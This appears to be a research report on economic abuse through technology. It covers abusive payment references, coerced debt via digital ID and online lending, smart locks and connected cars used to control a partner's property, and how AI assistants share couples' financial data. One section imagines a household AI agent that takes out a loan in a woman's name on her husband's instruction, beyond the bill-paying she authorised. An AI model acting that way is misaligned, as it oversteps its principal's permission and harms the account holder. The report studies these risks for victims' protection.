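A bank transfer usually carries a short reference, such as "rent" or "school shoes", to tell the recipient what the money is for. Some abusers use the reference to send insults or threats. None of the 30 apps in the audit stopped the researchers from sending crude language, although 17 filtered messages in some way, for example by rejecting special characters. Twenty-two of the apps allowed payments of less than one dollar, so an abuser could send many messages for very little money.

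The recipient has few ways to stop these messages. In most of the apps, she could not block the sender. In the others, blocking him may stop the payment as well as the message, and she may need that payment, such as child maintenance, for food or rent. Which?'s *6 banking changes needed to help victims of financial abuse* quotes Nicola Sharp-Jeffs, the founder of Surviving Economic Abuse, as saying that such payments create an "invisible chain to the abuser". To be paid another way, she would have to contact the other parent and rely on him to agree.

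Ex-partners who share children may also have practical reasons to stay in contact. In another of the audit's fictional cases, a divorced father's ex-wife writes abuse in the payment reference whenever they settle up for the children's expenses. He could block her, but he still needs to reach her about their three teenagers.

Abusers can also use a bank's security alerts to harass their partners. Some of the clinic's clients received large numbers of alerts about attempts to log in to their accounts, and believed the abuser was triggering these instead of contacting them directly. Switching off the alerts would have stopped the harassment but left the clients without warning of a real break-in.

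LBC's *Fifth of young men ‘do not consider controlling someone’s spending to be abuse’* reports that a 2026 campaign by the British government and several banks lists abusive payment references as one of four forms of economic abuse, and that banks are introducing software to detect them.

### How many young women experience it

Five of the professionals in the audit interviews said they needed figures on how common or severe these attacks were before they could make a business case for change. An online Ipsos survey of 1,992 women and girls aged 16 to 24 in Britain now provides some. It ran from 13 to 30 March 2026, with quotas for age, region and ethnicity. According to Surviving Economic Abuse's *One in three girls experiences economic abuse before 18*, 36% had experienced economic abuse by a partner or ex-partner in the previous 12 months.

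LBC's *Digital financial products used as ‘weapons of abuse’ against women and girls* reports that, in the same survey by the charity, 19% of the whole sample had experienced economic abuse through a digital financial product within the year. That is about half of those who had experienced any economic abuse. A partner or ex-partner had kept login details from 12% and had controlled the digital wallets of 12%, though the two groups probably overlap.

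Surviving Economic Abuse's *SEA 2026 Young People's Impact Poll* (2026) shows that the questions were broader than those descriptions suggest. The question about login details covered "key accounts", such as online banking, utilities and email, so some of the 12% may have had full access to their bank. The question about digital wallets covered attempted as well as actual control. No item in the list mentions digital financial products, so the 19% probably combines several answers. The survey also had the same weaknesses as the charity's earlier one.

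Among the young women in the survey who had experienced economic abuse, 36% said it had prevented them from leaving the relationship, or about 13% of everyone surveyed. *Survivors’ Needs* (Royal, 2025) reports that nearly a quarter of affected women in the charity's 2024 UK survey said the same. Young women may find it harder to leave because they have had less time to build up savings, but neither survey tested that explanation.

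The 36% covers economic abuse of every kind, including stolen cash and sabotaged jobs, so it does not show how many women were abused through an app. Of the same group, 43% had got into financial difficulty because of the abuse and 17% had borrowed money for essentials or bills. Nearly a third had looked for information or help online, which an abuser can cut off by taking the phone.

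## Debt and payments made in a partner's name

Coerced debt is debt that someone takes out in a partner's name by force, threat or fraud. It lets an abuser take money his partner has not yet earned, as well as the money she already has. He may borrow secretly with her details, so that she first hears of the loan when a debt collector writes to her. He may also make her apply herself, in which case she knows about the loan but did not freely agree to it. Most older rules against fraud help only with secret loans. A new Vermont law covers both situations, according to Orrick's *Vermont enacts coerced debt protections and authorizes bank transaction holds* (2026).

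### Why online lending makes it faster

Applying for a loan once meant visiting a branch, where an employee might notice that the husband did all the talking, but nobody at the lender sees the couple when they apply online. In Denmark, where most people prove their identity with a phone app called MitID, lenders can approve "quick loans" within minutes and pay the money into any bank account, according to The Fuller Project's *‘A chain around the ankle’*. The named borrower has little time to discover the application or ask for advice, and the money may never appear in her account. Credit for small purchases carries a similar risk. LBC reports that 7% of the young women in the 2026 British survey had a partner or ex-partner take out credit in their name against their will, including from "buy now, pay later" lenders.

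Stronger identity checks offer limited protection. Denmark's previous digital ID, NemID, used a password and a card of printed codes. A woman whom The Fuller Project calls Mary said her husband had used her NemID to enter her bank account about 21 times. Its replacement, MitID, usually scans the user's face, which makes secret use harder. But the criminologist Malte Bundgaard Kolze points out that an abusive partner can persuade or force a woman to scan her face. The scan may then count against her, because it suggests that she approved a loan in person.

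### The Swedish interviews

Swedes also use an electronic ID (eID) on their phones to bank and borrow. Evertsson, Henrikson and Nyman (2024) drew on interviews with women who had experienced violence by a partner. Some abusers threatened violence to make a woman take out a quick loan with her eID. Others secretly used a partner's eID to take out a high-interest loan. Open or implied threats lay behind almost all the financial exploitation the women described.

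Some of the men phoned or sent messages threatening violence unless the woman transferred money from her savings. Because she carried her phone everywhere, a man could make this demand even while she was at work. If she gave in, she would make the transfer herself, so it would look normal to the bank.

Evertsson and colleagues also conclude that security designed to stop strangers does little against a partner. They think it is naive to expect a return to cash, so they ask lenders and policymakers to find ways to protect people who bank digitally.

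The interviews cannot show how common this is, but other Nordic evidence suggests that such cases are not unusual among people who seek help. *Digital technologies and economic abuse in intimate relationships* (Kaittila, Tihveräinen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 102 written survey responses from Finnish professionals who work with victims, and on focus groups with 15 professionals. These professionals also described abusers who used a victim's identity for financial gain. In Denmark, the charity Danner found that almost half the women in its counselling programme had experienced economic abuse. Of those, 17% (about 8% of all the women in the programme) had a partner who ran up debt or applied for public money in their name.

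The Swedish National Audit Office's *Shortcomings in the Government's efforts to tackle economic abuse* (2025) found that an abuser can easily take control of a partner's finances with her eID, and that the government had ignored economic abuse when it drafted laws in many high-risk areas. It also found that the police rarely investigate economic abuse as a form of domestic violence.

### Searching nearly a million complaints

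Many victims never describe what happened as abuse and instead report it to their bank as a billing error or a stolen card. In *Shortchanged*, Bhattacharya, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for such victims among complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. Four of the five authors worked for JPMorgan Chase, and the fifth, Bellini, had studied the New York clinic's cases.

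In June 2022, researchers downloaded 2,760,540 complaints, of which 973,860 included the customer's own account of events. They searched these accounts for references to a partner within ten words of a term linked to financial abuse. They read the 1,179 matches and kept 288.

A word search misses people who describe abuse in other terms. The researchers therefore used language models to turn each complaint into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and grouped the complaints by those numbers. They read samples from the groups that contained the most known cases, added the new cases they found, and repeated the process. Six rounds produced 513 complaints, of which 221 did not match the original word search. After removing duplicates and resubmissions, they analysed 464.

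The researchers measured accuracy only for the list of partner words, using a sample of 100 complaints. Of the complaints the list flagged, 95% mentioned a partner (precision), and the list flagged 93% of the complaints that mentioned one (recall). These figures do not measure how well the whole process found abuse. The 464 complaints are therefore useful for studying what goes wrong, but not for estimating how often it happens.

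The most common problem, in 186 complaints, was that someone had opened a bank or credit account in the complainant's name. Another 141 concerned a partner who had neglected a financial duty, such as paying child support or a debt that a divorce settlement had assigned to him. The complaints involved products such as credit cards, loans, joint accounts and mortgages. Few involved payment apps, but the CFPB did not yet track many of the companies that run them.

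In 101 cases the complainant had not known about the accounts. Those debts came to $656,256, or about $6,500 per case. People often discovered the debts through a credit report or a call from a debt collector. Ex-husbands appeared in 32% of the complaints and ex-wives in 24%. Only one complainant used the term "financial abuse", so a bank that relies on customers using that term will miss almost all of these cases.

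Banks often demanded proof from complainants who had already asked them for help, and some would not release the documents a customer needed until she had proved the abuse. One complainant received the statements in a locked file, and the company refused to provide the password. Staff also gave dangerous advice, such as to take the matter up with the abuser. A woman whose husband had opened a card in her name was told to file a police report, but she feared he would hurt her if she did. Some employees were sympathetic but felt powerless. A bank teller told one woman that she believed her but would lose her own job if she helped.

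### When a payment looks authorised

One complainant said an ex-boyfriend had stolen her phone, switched off her notifications and sent himself $10,000 through a payment app. The company decided the payment was not fraudulent because the two had paid each other before. This is a poor test for couples, since almost any couple will have exchanged money for rent or groceries. In another case, a card company began refunding a man whose ex-girlfriend had used his card, then reversed its decision because she had lived in the same household.

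The lender or payment company can check the name, password and device. In these cases those details are often correct, so the company treats the transaction as authorised. The customer says that she did not consent, or that she agreed only because she was afraid. Both accounts may be true, because correct credentials are evidence of who applied but offer little evidence of why.

Fraud rules help most when the customer can show that somebody else made the transaction. US identity theft laws offer remedies to people when someone borrows using their stolen details, and customers can dispute debts wrongly listed as theirs on a credit report. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Act No. 23 (2025) Study; Protections for Victims of Coerced Debt* (2026) explains that these protections do not cover loans that people took out under duress. A woman who signed because her husband threatened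 her cannot truthfully say that somebody else applied, and her credit report is accurate in the narrow sense that she did borrow the money.

Lenders have reasonable objections to widening the rules. They would have to judge what happened inside a relationship, and a credit report without the unpaid loan might make a borrower look safer than she is. Some people would also lie. After a 2021 federal law let victims of human trafficking remove damaging entries from their credit reports, social media accounts promoted false trafficking claims as a "credit hack". But the Vermont regulator knew of no harm to lending in the states that had coerced debt laws. Advocates expect few people to use the laws, because victims usually have more urgent problems than their credit. The laws are too new for anyone to be sure. Still, the risk of false claims is a good reason to ask for evidence.

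A lender that cancels a forced loan may lose money through no fault of its own. But it is usually better able than the victim to absorb the loss or pursue the abuser, and the victim may still be living with him.

### Relief in the United States

In December 2024 the CFPB began considering whether to treat coerced debt as identity theft under federal credit reporting rules. By January 2026 it had taken no public step beyond collecting comments. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Law Will Protect Survivors of Domestic Violence, Older Adults* lists nine states with their own coerced debt laws: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Maine, Minnesota, Nevada, New York, Texas and Vermont. RMAI's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Coerced Debt Law*, an alert from a debt industry association, adds Kentucky.

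The laws differ in which debts they cover. An unsecured debt, such as a credit card balance, is not backed by property like a house or car that the lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay.

| State | Debts covered | When the debt arose |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | All except mortgages | September 2021 or later |
| California | Unsecured debts | July 2023 or later; older debts only as a defence in court |
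| Connecticut | Unsecured credit cards | January 2025 or later |
| New York | Unsecured debts, and car loans in part | Mid-June 2026 or later |
| Vermont | Secured and unsecured debts | Any time, but the main rules start in July 2028 |

Advocates told the Vermont regulator that people most often challenge credit cards and car loans, so Connecticut's law leaves out one of the two most commonly challenged kinds of debt. New York legislators narrowed their law in March 2026, three months before it took effect. Quinn and Dodge (2026), in *New York Amends, Delays Coerced Debt Law*, explain that a lender there can still repossess and sell a car, and the borrower can use coercion as a defence only against what she still owes after the sale. The amended definition lists threats, manipulation and other forms of pressure, so a victim whose partner secretly took out a loan in her name would presumably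 still have to rely on identity theft rules.

In New York, a borrower who was forced into an unsecured debt sends the lender a statement and supporting evidence. The lender then has ten business days to stop collecting and, according to National Law Review's *New York Revised Coerced Debt Protections* (2026), 30 business days to complete its review. The law also lets the borrower bring a civil claim against the person who forced the debt on her. Vermont will accept a report to a law enforcement agency, a court order, or a sworn certification from a qualified professional. The certification matters to people who are afraid to go to the police.

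Even a successful claim may not undo all the damage. Under California's and Connecticut's laws, borrowers do not get back payments they have already made, and federal tax law generally treats a cancelled debt as income. Damage to a credit record can matter as much as the lost money. CBS News describes a woman who moved with her two children into a cockroach-infested flat in the Bronx because her credit score had fallen from around 800 to 460 and no other landlord would accept her.

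### Relief in Britain and Denmark

Britain has no comparable statutory procedure for cancelling coerced debts. Lenders have guidance from the financial regulator and a voluntary code on financial abuse. According to Royal, 29 firms had signed the code by April 2025. A victim's chances of getting a debt cancelled therefore depend partly on the lender.

The British government has concentrated on credit records. Its *Financial Inclusion Strategy*, published in 2025, promised to tackle the effect of coerced debt on victims' credit files. In March 2026 the Treasury was still developing options for how lenders should report such debts, the minister Livermore (2026) said in *Credit Rating*. In *Filed away*, the debt charity StepChange calls for a remedy by the end of 2026 and free removal of court judgments in cases of economic abuse. A cleaner credit file would help a victim rent a flat, but she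 could still owe the debt.

Two announcements in November 2026 offer more direct help. The Money Advice Liaison Group's *£3.5m funding to help economic abuse survivors regain financial independence* (2026) reports new public funding for debt advice. The Scottish Government's *Supporting victims of domestic abuse* proposes changing council tax, a local property tax. Councils can pursue either partner for the whole bill. Under the proposal, which has only reached consultation, abuse survivors who met the criteria would owe only half and could ask the council to reduce or cancel the rest.

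Denmark compensates some victims of digital signature fraud, but The Fuller Project reports that the scheme does not cover a victim whose partner borrows in her name and sends the money straight to his own account. A conviction may not protect her either. In 2017 a man used his girlfriend's NemID digital signature to borrow 40,000 kroner, about $6,200. A court convicted him of fraud, yet one of the banks sued her for the loan and the interest. The European Union plans to introduce similar digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, so lenders elsewhere may soon face the same disputes.

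### If an AI agent completes the application

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as filling in forms or making payments. An agent that could apply for credit would make it harder to establish who consented. Unlike the Nordic and American cases, this risk is inferred from how such agents work.

Suppose a woman gives a household assistant access to her bank account so that it can pay the electricity bill. Her husband uses the same assistant and tells it to take out a £3,000 loan in her name. The assistant also knows her income and address. The lender could argue that she had authorised the assistant, and she could reply that she had authorised it only to pay bills. They would have to settle whether her permission to use the account covered borrowing and whose instruction the assistant had followed. The assistant could also apply to several lenders before she noticed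 the first loan.

The agent's records might help her. A log showing that the request came from her husband's phone while she was at work would be better evidence than many of the CFPB's complainants had. But if he owns the account, he may be able to delete the log or refuse to share it. He could also have typed the request on her phone. If he stood over her while she gave the instruction herself, even a complete log would show only that she had asked for a loan.

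## Connected homes and cars as control over property

People control smart locks, thermostats and cars through online accounts. The account owner, whose login controls the settings and other people's access, can decide who enters the home, how warm it is and who can start the car, even if the deed or the car's title names somebody else. Most of the research is about abusers using these devices to follow and watch their partners, but the economic harm consists of lost use, extra bills, damage and exclusion from the home.

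### Who controls a front door

Legal ownership of a home or car depends on documents such as a deed or title. Occupation means living in the house or driving the car from day to day, sometimes under a court order. Administrative control is the power to change a device's settings and decide who else may use it. The person who owns or rents a home can usually change an ordinary lock, so few people with such locks need to think about administrative control separately.

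Suppose a woman buys a flat and her boyfriend later moves in. He fits a smart lock, sets it up with his own email address and gives her a code. After they split up and he moves out, he can still delete her code remotely and lock her out of the flat she owns. She can call a locksmith, but she will have to pay for the visit and a new lock, and may have to prove that she lives there.

Her position is weaker if the flat is his and a court has let her stay until the divorce, because she has the right to live there but the lock she wants to remove is his property. If they own the flat jointly, both have a claim to it and perhaps to the lock. The app typically lists users and their permissions, but has nowhere to record who owns the property or who has the right to live there.

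Unequal control over household devices often begins innocently, because one partner likes gadgets and the other is glad not to set them up. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 study by Geeng and Roesner of homes with several users, which found that whoever installs the devices has the most control over them and may deliberately restrict what the other residents can do. In ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims*, Leonie Tanczer of University College London points out that the buyer may have installed a device in a shared home without their partner's agreement. She adds that separate accounts and good privacy settings may not help, because an abuser can stop the other person from using them.

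Having one administrator is therefore poor evidence of abuse. Refusing the other partner's request for the thermostat code, or sharing the code and then changing it after an argument, is stronger evidence.

In *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, a review of earlier research, Alshehri and Ben Salem (2020) argue that smart homes make abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser. One likely reason is that he can act remotely. For example, he can turn off the boiler with an app while he is at work, and his partner may think it has broken.

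### What abusers have done in homes

Between June 2022 and April 2023, Stephenson and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals who had supported victims of abuse carried out through connected devices and three people who had experienced it. All of them had links to victim services in the American Midwest or Northeast. They described 39 instances, counting each combination of victim, device and type of abuse once.

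Seven of the 20 participants described abusers who interfered with things in the home, such as the heating, lights or television. In one case, flickering lights kept the victim awake and the changing temperature raised the energy bill. Two participants described abusers who restricted access. One abuser changed the code on a shared smart lock, locking the victim out of the house, and the other changed the Wi-Fi password.

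By comparison, 14 participants described hidden tracking devices. The researchers warn that in such a small study, these counts may misrepresent how important each kind of abuse is. Still, there is much less evidence that abusers use smart locks to shut people out of their homes than that they use devices to spy.

The interviews are more informative about how hard it can be to regain control. One participant, who stayed in the family home with the children after separating from their partner, wanted to transfer the smart light bulbs to their own name but was told that the divorce court would have to settle it. The participant also asked Amazon to unlink the partner's account from the video doorbell, but Amazon said it could not do so without the partner's password.

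Another abuser had changed the code on a smart thermostat. At a restraining order hearing, the judge asked him for the code, and the woman living in the house could then reset it. This worked because someone with authority over the abuser treated the thermostat as part of the home. Other participants said that a restraining order could make an abuser leave the house without expressly requiring him to give up its devices.

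Throwing the devices away can be expensive. The participant with the light bulbs expected that if they got rid of any security equipment, the partner would replace it, which would have left them shorter of money. But keeping the devices takes work. A friend spent a couple of hours changing the Wi-Fi password and reconnecting everything in the house.

Stephenson and colleagues propose giving administrative control of a home's devices to everyone who lives there, with exceptions for children and guests, and removing it from anyone who has moved out. This rule would have solved the doorbell problem. But a woman who flees a house she owns and leaves her husband there would lose control of the devices, while he would keep it. The researchers acknowledge that their rule may conflict with legal ownership.

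### Cars that someone else controls

An abusive partner can use an app to interfere with the other person's use of a car, much as they could by hiding the keys before a shift. University of New South Wales researchers examined 15 car brands sold in Australia for the report *No Safe Distance*. The figures below are based on the share of brands with each feature, as given in Australasian Lawyer's *Connected cars pose domestic and family violence risks, UNSW report warns* (2026) and Media Drum World's *How smart-car apps are being used for coercive control* (2026).

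| Feature | Brands (of 15) | How an abuser could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote unlocking or access | 13 | Leave the car open to thieves |
| Remote climate control | 12 | Make the car unbearably hot or cold |
| Digital key on a phone | 10 | Cancel the key and strand the driver |
| Speed or acceleration limits | 3 | Keep the driver off the motorway |

These figures describe what the cars can do and do not measure abuse. According to Media Drum World, the researchers found three ways an abuser might get access: he may own the car and have set up the account, his partner may have added him as a second user, or he may have impersonated her to open an account. A driver who discovers the problem may still have no way to switch the feature off.

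In a Sydney court case, a man used an app to control his former partner's Tesla. She had bought the car during their relationship and had trouble with its technology. Jalopnik's *'I Am In Your Car. I Am In Your Maps'* reports that he offered to help but said the car would have to be registered in his name. She agreed only so that he could help. She left him in October 2025, and the next month he began setting the temperature to extremes and interrupting the charging, so that she came back to a car without a full battery. According to elDiarioAR's *Cómo el Tesla de una mujer fue controlado a distancia*, he also switched on a mode meant for parking attendants, which cut the car's speed to 40 km/h while she was on the road.

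He pleaded guilty to 30 charges, most of them unrelated to the car, and received a sentence of two years and three months. The car was one part of a longer pattern of economic abuse. The judge found that he had also invented job opportunities to make her dependent on him and had forced her to pass up others.

The woman in that case had given up the registration, but keeping it did not help an American woman whom Forbes calls Jane. Hindustan Times' *Man used BMW app to harass and track ex-wife, remotely start engine* relays her account that her ex-husband used an app to start her engine and open her doors and windows. Once she found the windows open in the rain and the interior soaked. She showed the local dealership her protective order, her divorce decree and proof that the car was hers. Staff said they had no authority to remove him and that she would have to buy another car. She did, after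 paying off the $10,000 she still owed on the BMW.

BMW told Forbes that its customer service team can remove abusive users and that it had no record of a complaint from her area. The dealership was a separate business, so she may have asked the wrong company, though she could hardly be expected to know that.

eKathimerini's *Your car is tracking you. Abusive partners may be, too* describes a third case, in which a woman in Louisiana drove a Mercedes and made the loan payments, but the couple had put the loan and title in her husband's name because he had the better credit score. During the divorce, a court gave her sole use of the car, but Mercedes representatives told her that he was the customer and would keep his access to the app. Hill (2024) reported in The New York Times that other carmakers' customer service agents were also unable to help when the abuser owned or co-owned the car.

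Mercedes cited the husband's legal ownership as its reason for leaving his access in place, but the BMW dealership would not act for a woman who legally owned her car. In both cases, the man kept control of the app. A partner with poor credit may be especially exposed, because the couple has an ordinary financial reason to put the car in the other person's name. If her credit is poor because he ran up debts in her name, that earlier abuse also helps him control the car.

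### Faults that keep a former partner connected

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reviewed the design of connected devices in *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (May 2026). Many devices do not have an easily accessible list of the people and other devices with access, so a woman whose heating keeps turning off may not realise that her ex-husband can still control it. The websites that manage such devices often have weak security and do not alert the user when somebody tries to log in. He could therefore use her password to change the settings or remove her access without her knowing.

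After a relationship ends, a former partner may also keep control through shared IDs, family accounts, paired keys and secondary profiles until somebody removes each one. Even one remaining connection may be enough to let them control the front door. eSafety notes elsewhere that phones, watches, car apps, doorbells and modems have to be dealt with separately, which makes it easy to miss one.

Much of this comes from *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence* (Brown, Harkin and Tanczer, 2024), which used abusability testing to check how easily someone could use a product to cause harm. Between January and April 2020, two of the researchers set up 13 devices by following the manufacturers' instructions, and did not try to hack anything. They tried each device as both victim and abuser, with both main and secondary accounts. They used two phones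 and two laptops, sometimes to act as different users.

They found that the main user could configure devices in ways that gave them power over secondary users. They also listed seven design faults, most of which make it easier to watch someone secretly. Two of these faults matter more for control of property. Many devices let someone take over an account by requesting a new password, which is easy for a partner who can read the victim's email. Devices also lacked accessible records of who had used them. An advocate told Stephenson and colleagues about a woman whose partner was harassing her through a thermostat, and said, "Does she have proof that it was him? No." Without a record, she would also struggle to show a court why her heating bill had gone up.

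The tests are limited evidence about property because the sample included an air-conditioning controller and a light bulb, but no lock or car. Manufacturers may also have fixed some of the faults since 2020. eSafety's 2026 paper is not independent confirmation, because it cites the study for its finding about login alerts and its list of missing features closely matches the researchers' list. Better records could also help abusers, because some abusers in the American interviews used activity logs to see when a partner left the house.

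### How common it is

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often abusers use connected homes or cars to deprive a partner of property. eSafety cites a survey of more than 4,500 Australian adults in which 51% had experienced some form of technology-facilitated abuse. Of those, 37% (about 19% of everyone surveyed) said it happened in a current or former relationship. But these figures include threatening messages and much other abuse that doesn't involve connected homes or cars. eSafety also says that surveys tend to measure single incidents, so they miss continuing patterns of control.

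The remaining evidence comes mainly from people who sought help. *Design failures make smart cars a new weapon for violent partners*, from the regulator eSafety, reports that frontline workers have described abusers who lock car doors remotely or use "kill switches" to stop a partner from driving beyond a certain distance, but it gives no number of cases. Media Drum World says that referrals to the British charity Refuge for economic and technology-facilitated abuse rose by 78%, and that more of the cases now involve cars. Those cases include women whose partners forced them into car finance agreements, so the rise cannot be attributed to apps.

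News reports favour dramatic cases. Both the Tesla driver's ex-partner and Jane's ex-husband went to jail, and Forbes BiH's *Muškarac pretvorio BMV aplikaciju u alat za uznemiravanje bivše žene* describes Jane's case as extreme. Stephenson and colleagues struggled to find people to interview, which they attribute partly to abuse through connected devices being less common than other technology-facilitated abuse. They also note that victims often cannot prove it is happening, so some cases will never reach a support service. The number of people exposed is likely to grow as connected cars spread. eSafety cites an estimate that more than 90% of new cars sold in Australia by 2031 will have a built-in connection.

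## How AI assistants handle two partners' accounts and data

An AI assistant in a shared home, like a smart lock, often runs on one person's account. It may have access to bank records, shopping lists and months of conversation that concern both partners. In Axios' *AI moves into family life*, Daniel Zhang of Stanford University points out that one person's choice to use AI affects everyone in the household. The other partner may never have agreed to use of the assistant and may not have a login.

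Companies' help pages and announcements show how much power a product gives each partner, but not how couples use it. The abuse risks described below are therefore inferred from the products' design.

### Seeing, advising and acting

A product can give someone three levels of power over a partner's money. The lowest is seeing information, such as a bank balance or a list of purchases. The next is getting advice, such as a summary of a month's spending or a budget. The highest is having the product act for them by paying a shop, changing a setting or removing another user.

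The boundaries between levels aren't sharp. An assistant that fills in a transfer and waits for the customer to confirm it is still only advising, but the customer is one tap away from sending the money. The highest level also isn't always the most harmful. A speaker that can reorder washing powder gives an abusive husband little he didn't already have, while a list of his wife's card payments can show him where she goes and what she is planning.

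### Alexa+: one account for the home

Alexa+, the AI version of Amazon's voice assistant, lets the adults in a home share one account and one membership, according to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*. The account owner invites the others, who each create a profile and don't need the owner's password. These members can manage the home's Echo speakers, smart home devices and shared features such as Voice Purchasing, which lets people order goods by speaking. They can't switch to another person's profile in the Alexa app or open the owner's other Amazon services.

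This lets members do a good deal. A woman who did not buy the speaker, for example, can still use the app to turn up the heating. But the account belongs to one person, and Amazon's sharing guide does not explain how to remove a member, or how a member can leave and take her data with her. Amazon ties each profile to the account it was created on, so if she left, her profile would presumably stay with the owner's account.

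The household can limit voice orders to people whose voices Alexa recognises, and choose which of them may buy. This limit does not cover digital purchases, including Kindle books, Prime Video and Amazon Pay transactions, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. Members can manage Voice Purchasing too, so a member may be able to lift a restriction that the owner set.

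Many couples already have separate Amazon accounts, which they can link through Amazon Family. When someone adds another adult, Amazon treats this as permission to use the payment methods on their account. The adults also share shopping lists, and one partner's notifications may appear on the other's devices unless somebody turns this off.

Alexa+ cannot switch between two accounts, so Amazon recommends one of two arrangements. The first is to register all the speakers to a single account, preferably the one that already has the most devices and routines. This saves work but tends to make the partner who likes gadgets the account owner, as with other smart home devices.

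The second arrangement keeps the accounts separate and upgrades each one. But to share the benefits of one Prime subscription, including Alexa+, the couple must also share their payment methods. To keep their cards separate too, they would presumably have to pay for two memberships.

### ChatGPT: one user, two people's money

In May 2026, OpenAI launched a personal finance feature in ChatGPT for Pro subscribers in the United States. By November, it had opened the feature to all personal plans there, including the free one. The user connects bank accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data from banks to apps. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. In November, OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* still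 listed moving money, paying bills and opening or closing accounts among the things the feature cannot do.

The feature has no role for a partner. One person logs in to the bank and chooses which accounts to connect, and the steps OpenAI describes do not include asking any other account holder. If a man connects a joint account, the shared data includes his wife's purchases from it. If she has her own bank login, she could connect the same account to her own ChatGPT, but she cannot see what he has asked about her spending.

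Users can also connect their Experian credit report. ChatGPT then alerts them to changes such as a new account or a lender's enquiry. This could warn a woman that her partner has borrowed in her name, as long as the alert goes to her.

ChatGPT also saves what users tell it about their finances as "financial memories" and uses them in later conversations. OpenAI's examples include a loan from the user's parents and rent that the user splits with a partner. The user can read and delete these memories, but the partner has no access to the account, so she could not see or correct an entry that described her as bad with money.

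When a user disconnects an account from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but conversations and memories remain until the user deletes them separately. A summary ChatGPT wrote of a woman's spending could therefore remain long after her husband disconnected the bank account.

The finance feature cannot spend money, but an AI agent on the same ChatGPT account now can. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that work in the background on tasks such as booking restaurants. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that a dot carries its memory from one app to another, and that it can read but not change anything when it works without being asked. In November OpenAI added a wallet that lets dots pay. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) says the wallet hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase.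 OpenAI first offered the wallet to Pro subscribers in the United States. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Plus subscribers could use dots too.

Before each payment, the user reviews the items and total and approves them with a face or fingerprint scan. This protects well against an agent that misunderstands a request or a shop that changes the price. But the scan confirms only that someone whose face or fingerprint is registered on the phone approved the purchase. It does not show whether the other holder of a joint account agreed, or whether the person approving felt free to refuse.

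The checks may also become less frequent. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, OpenAI expects users to eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on the amount, the type of purchase or the period. In its May announcement, OpenAI also described a plan with the software company Intuit to let people get a credit card recommendation and then submit an application inside ChatGPT, which could take them from advice to borrowing in one conversation.

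### Origin: two people who link their accounts

Origin, an American budgeting app, was designed to let couples share account information. *Many couples struggle to keep track of their finances* (Adamczyk, 2025) describes its partner feature, which launched in April 2025. One partner invites the other, and each then chooses which of their accounts to link. For example, a couple can share a joint credit card and leave out their personal cards.

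Both partners can then see their own accounts, each other's or the two combined, and the app can analyse their spending over several months. Origin also lets them set joint budgets and meet a financial planner together. The company does not describe any way for one partner to move the other's money.

The right to leave an account out helps only someone who can safely use it. A controlling husband who knows that his wife has a savings account will notice if it is missing. Still, with Origin each person decides about their own accounts, whereas with ChatGPT's finance feature only the person who connects the accounts decides.

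Leaving is also simpler, as Origin has a "Leave partnership" button and its instructions do not require the other person's agreement. The former partner can no longer see the leaver's transactions, balances and budgets, and the leaver keeps their own data. This comes close to unilateral exit, the ability to leave a shared service without the other person's consent and without losing one's own data. But the former partner also loses any shared goals and messages from the leaver's planner, which may include advice they had relied on.

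### How the three compare

| | Alexa+ on one account | ChatGPT with Finances | Origin with a linked partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the account? | The person whose Amazon account holds the devices | The person who logs in | Each partner joins and links their own accounts |
| Who can see what? | Members use their own profiles and cannot switch to another's in the app | The user sees every account they connect, including a partner's spending from a joint one | Each sees whatever the other has linked |
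| Who can spend or change things? | Members can manage devices and Voice Purchasing | Finances cannot move money, but a dot can pay once the user approves | Both can budget; Origin describes no way to move a partner's money |
| What does it keep? | A profile for each member, under the owner's account | Conversations and financial memories | Transactions, shared budgets and goals, planner messages |
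| Who can remove whom? | The owner sends invitations, but the sharing guide has no steps for removal | There is no second user to remove | Either can end the link |
| What happens to the data afterwards? | The sharing guide does not cover this | OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days; conversations and memories stay until the user deletes them | The leaver keeps their own data, and the other partner can no longer see it |

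Alexa+ gives a second adult real control over the home but leaves the account with one person. ChatGPT keeps each user's conversations private from the other, even conversations about that other person. Origin is the best of the three for a partner who wants to leave, but a partner who stays can also see more in it than in the other two.

### An assistant inside the bank

A bank's own assistant has an advantage over an outside app because the bank already knows who holds each account. The British bank Starling launched an assistant in March 2026 that answers questions about spending and helps customers plan transfers, The Paypers reports. On a joint account, the mandate would presumably still apply, which is the instruction to the bank on whether one holder can act alone or all must agree. If the mandate lets either holder act alone, an assistant that follows it will help either of them empty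 the account.

Starling has since added an optional tool that checks for signs of fraud before a customer makes a payment. If the customer wants to send £3,000 for a new partner's flight, for example, the tool asks how they met, how long they have been together and why the partner cannot pay. It may then suggest that the customer talk to the bank's staff.

These questions suit payments to a stranger met online. A woman whose husband of ten years is making her pay off his credit card could answer all of them truthfully without raising suspicion. The tool at least adds a pause and a question before the payment, and a bank could write other questions for it. But if her husband is watching the screen, even a well-chosen question could put her at risk.

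### What the AI companies' rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should treat instructions from different people. Other companies build products on these models, so the rules could affect household assistants that carry neither company's name.

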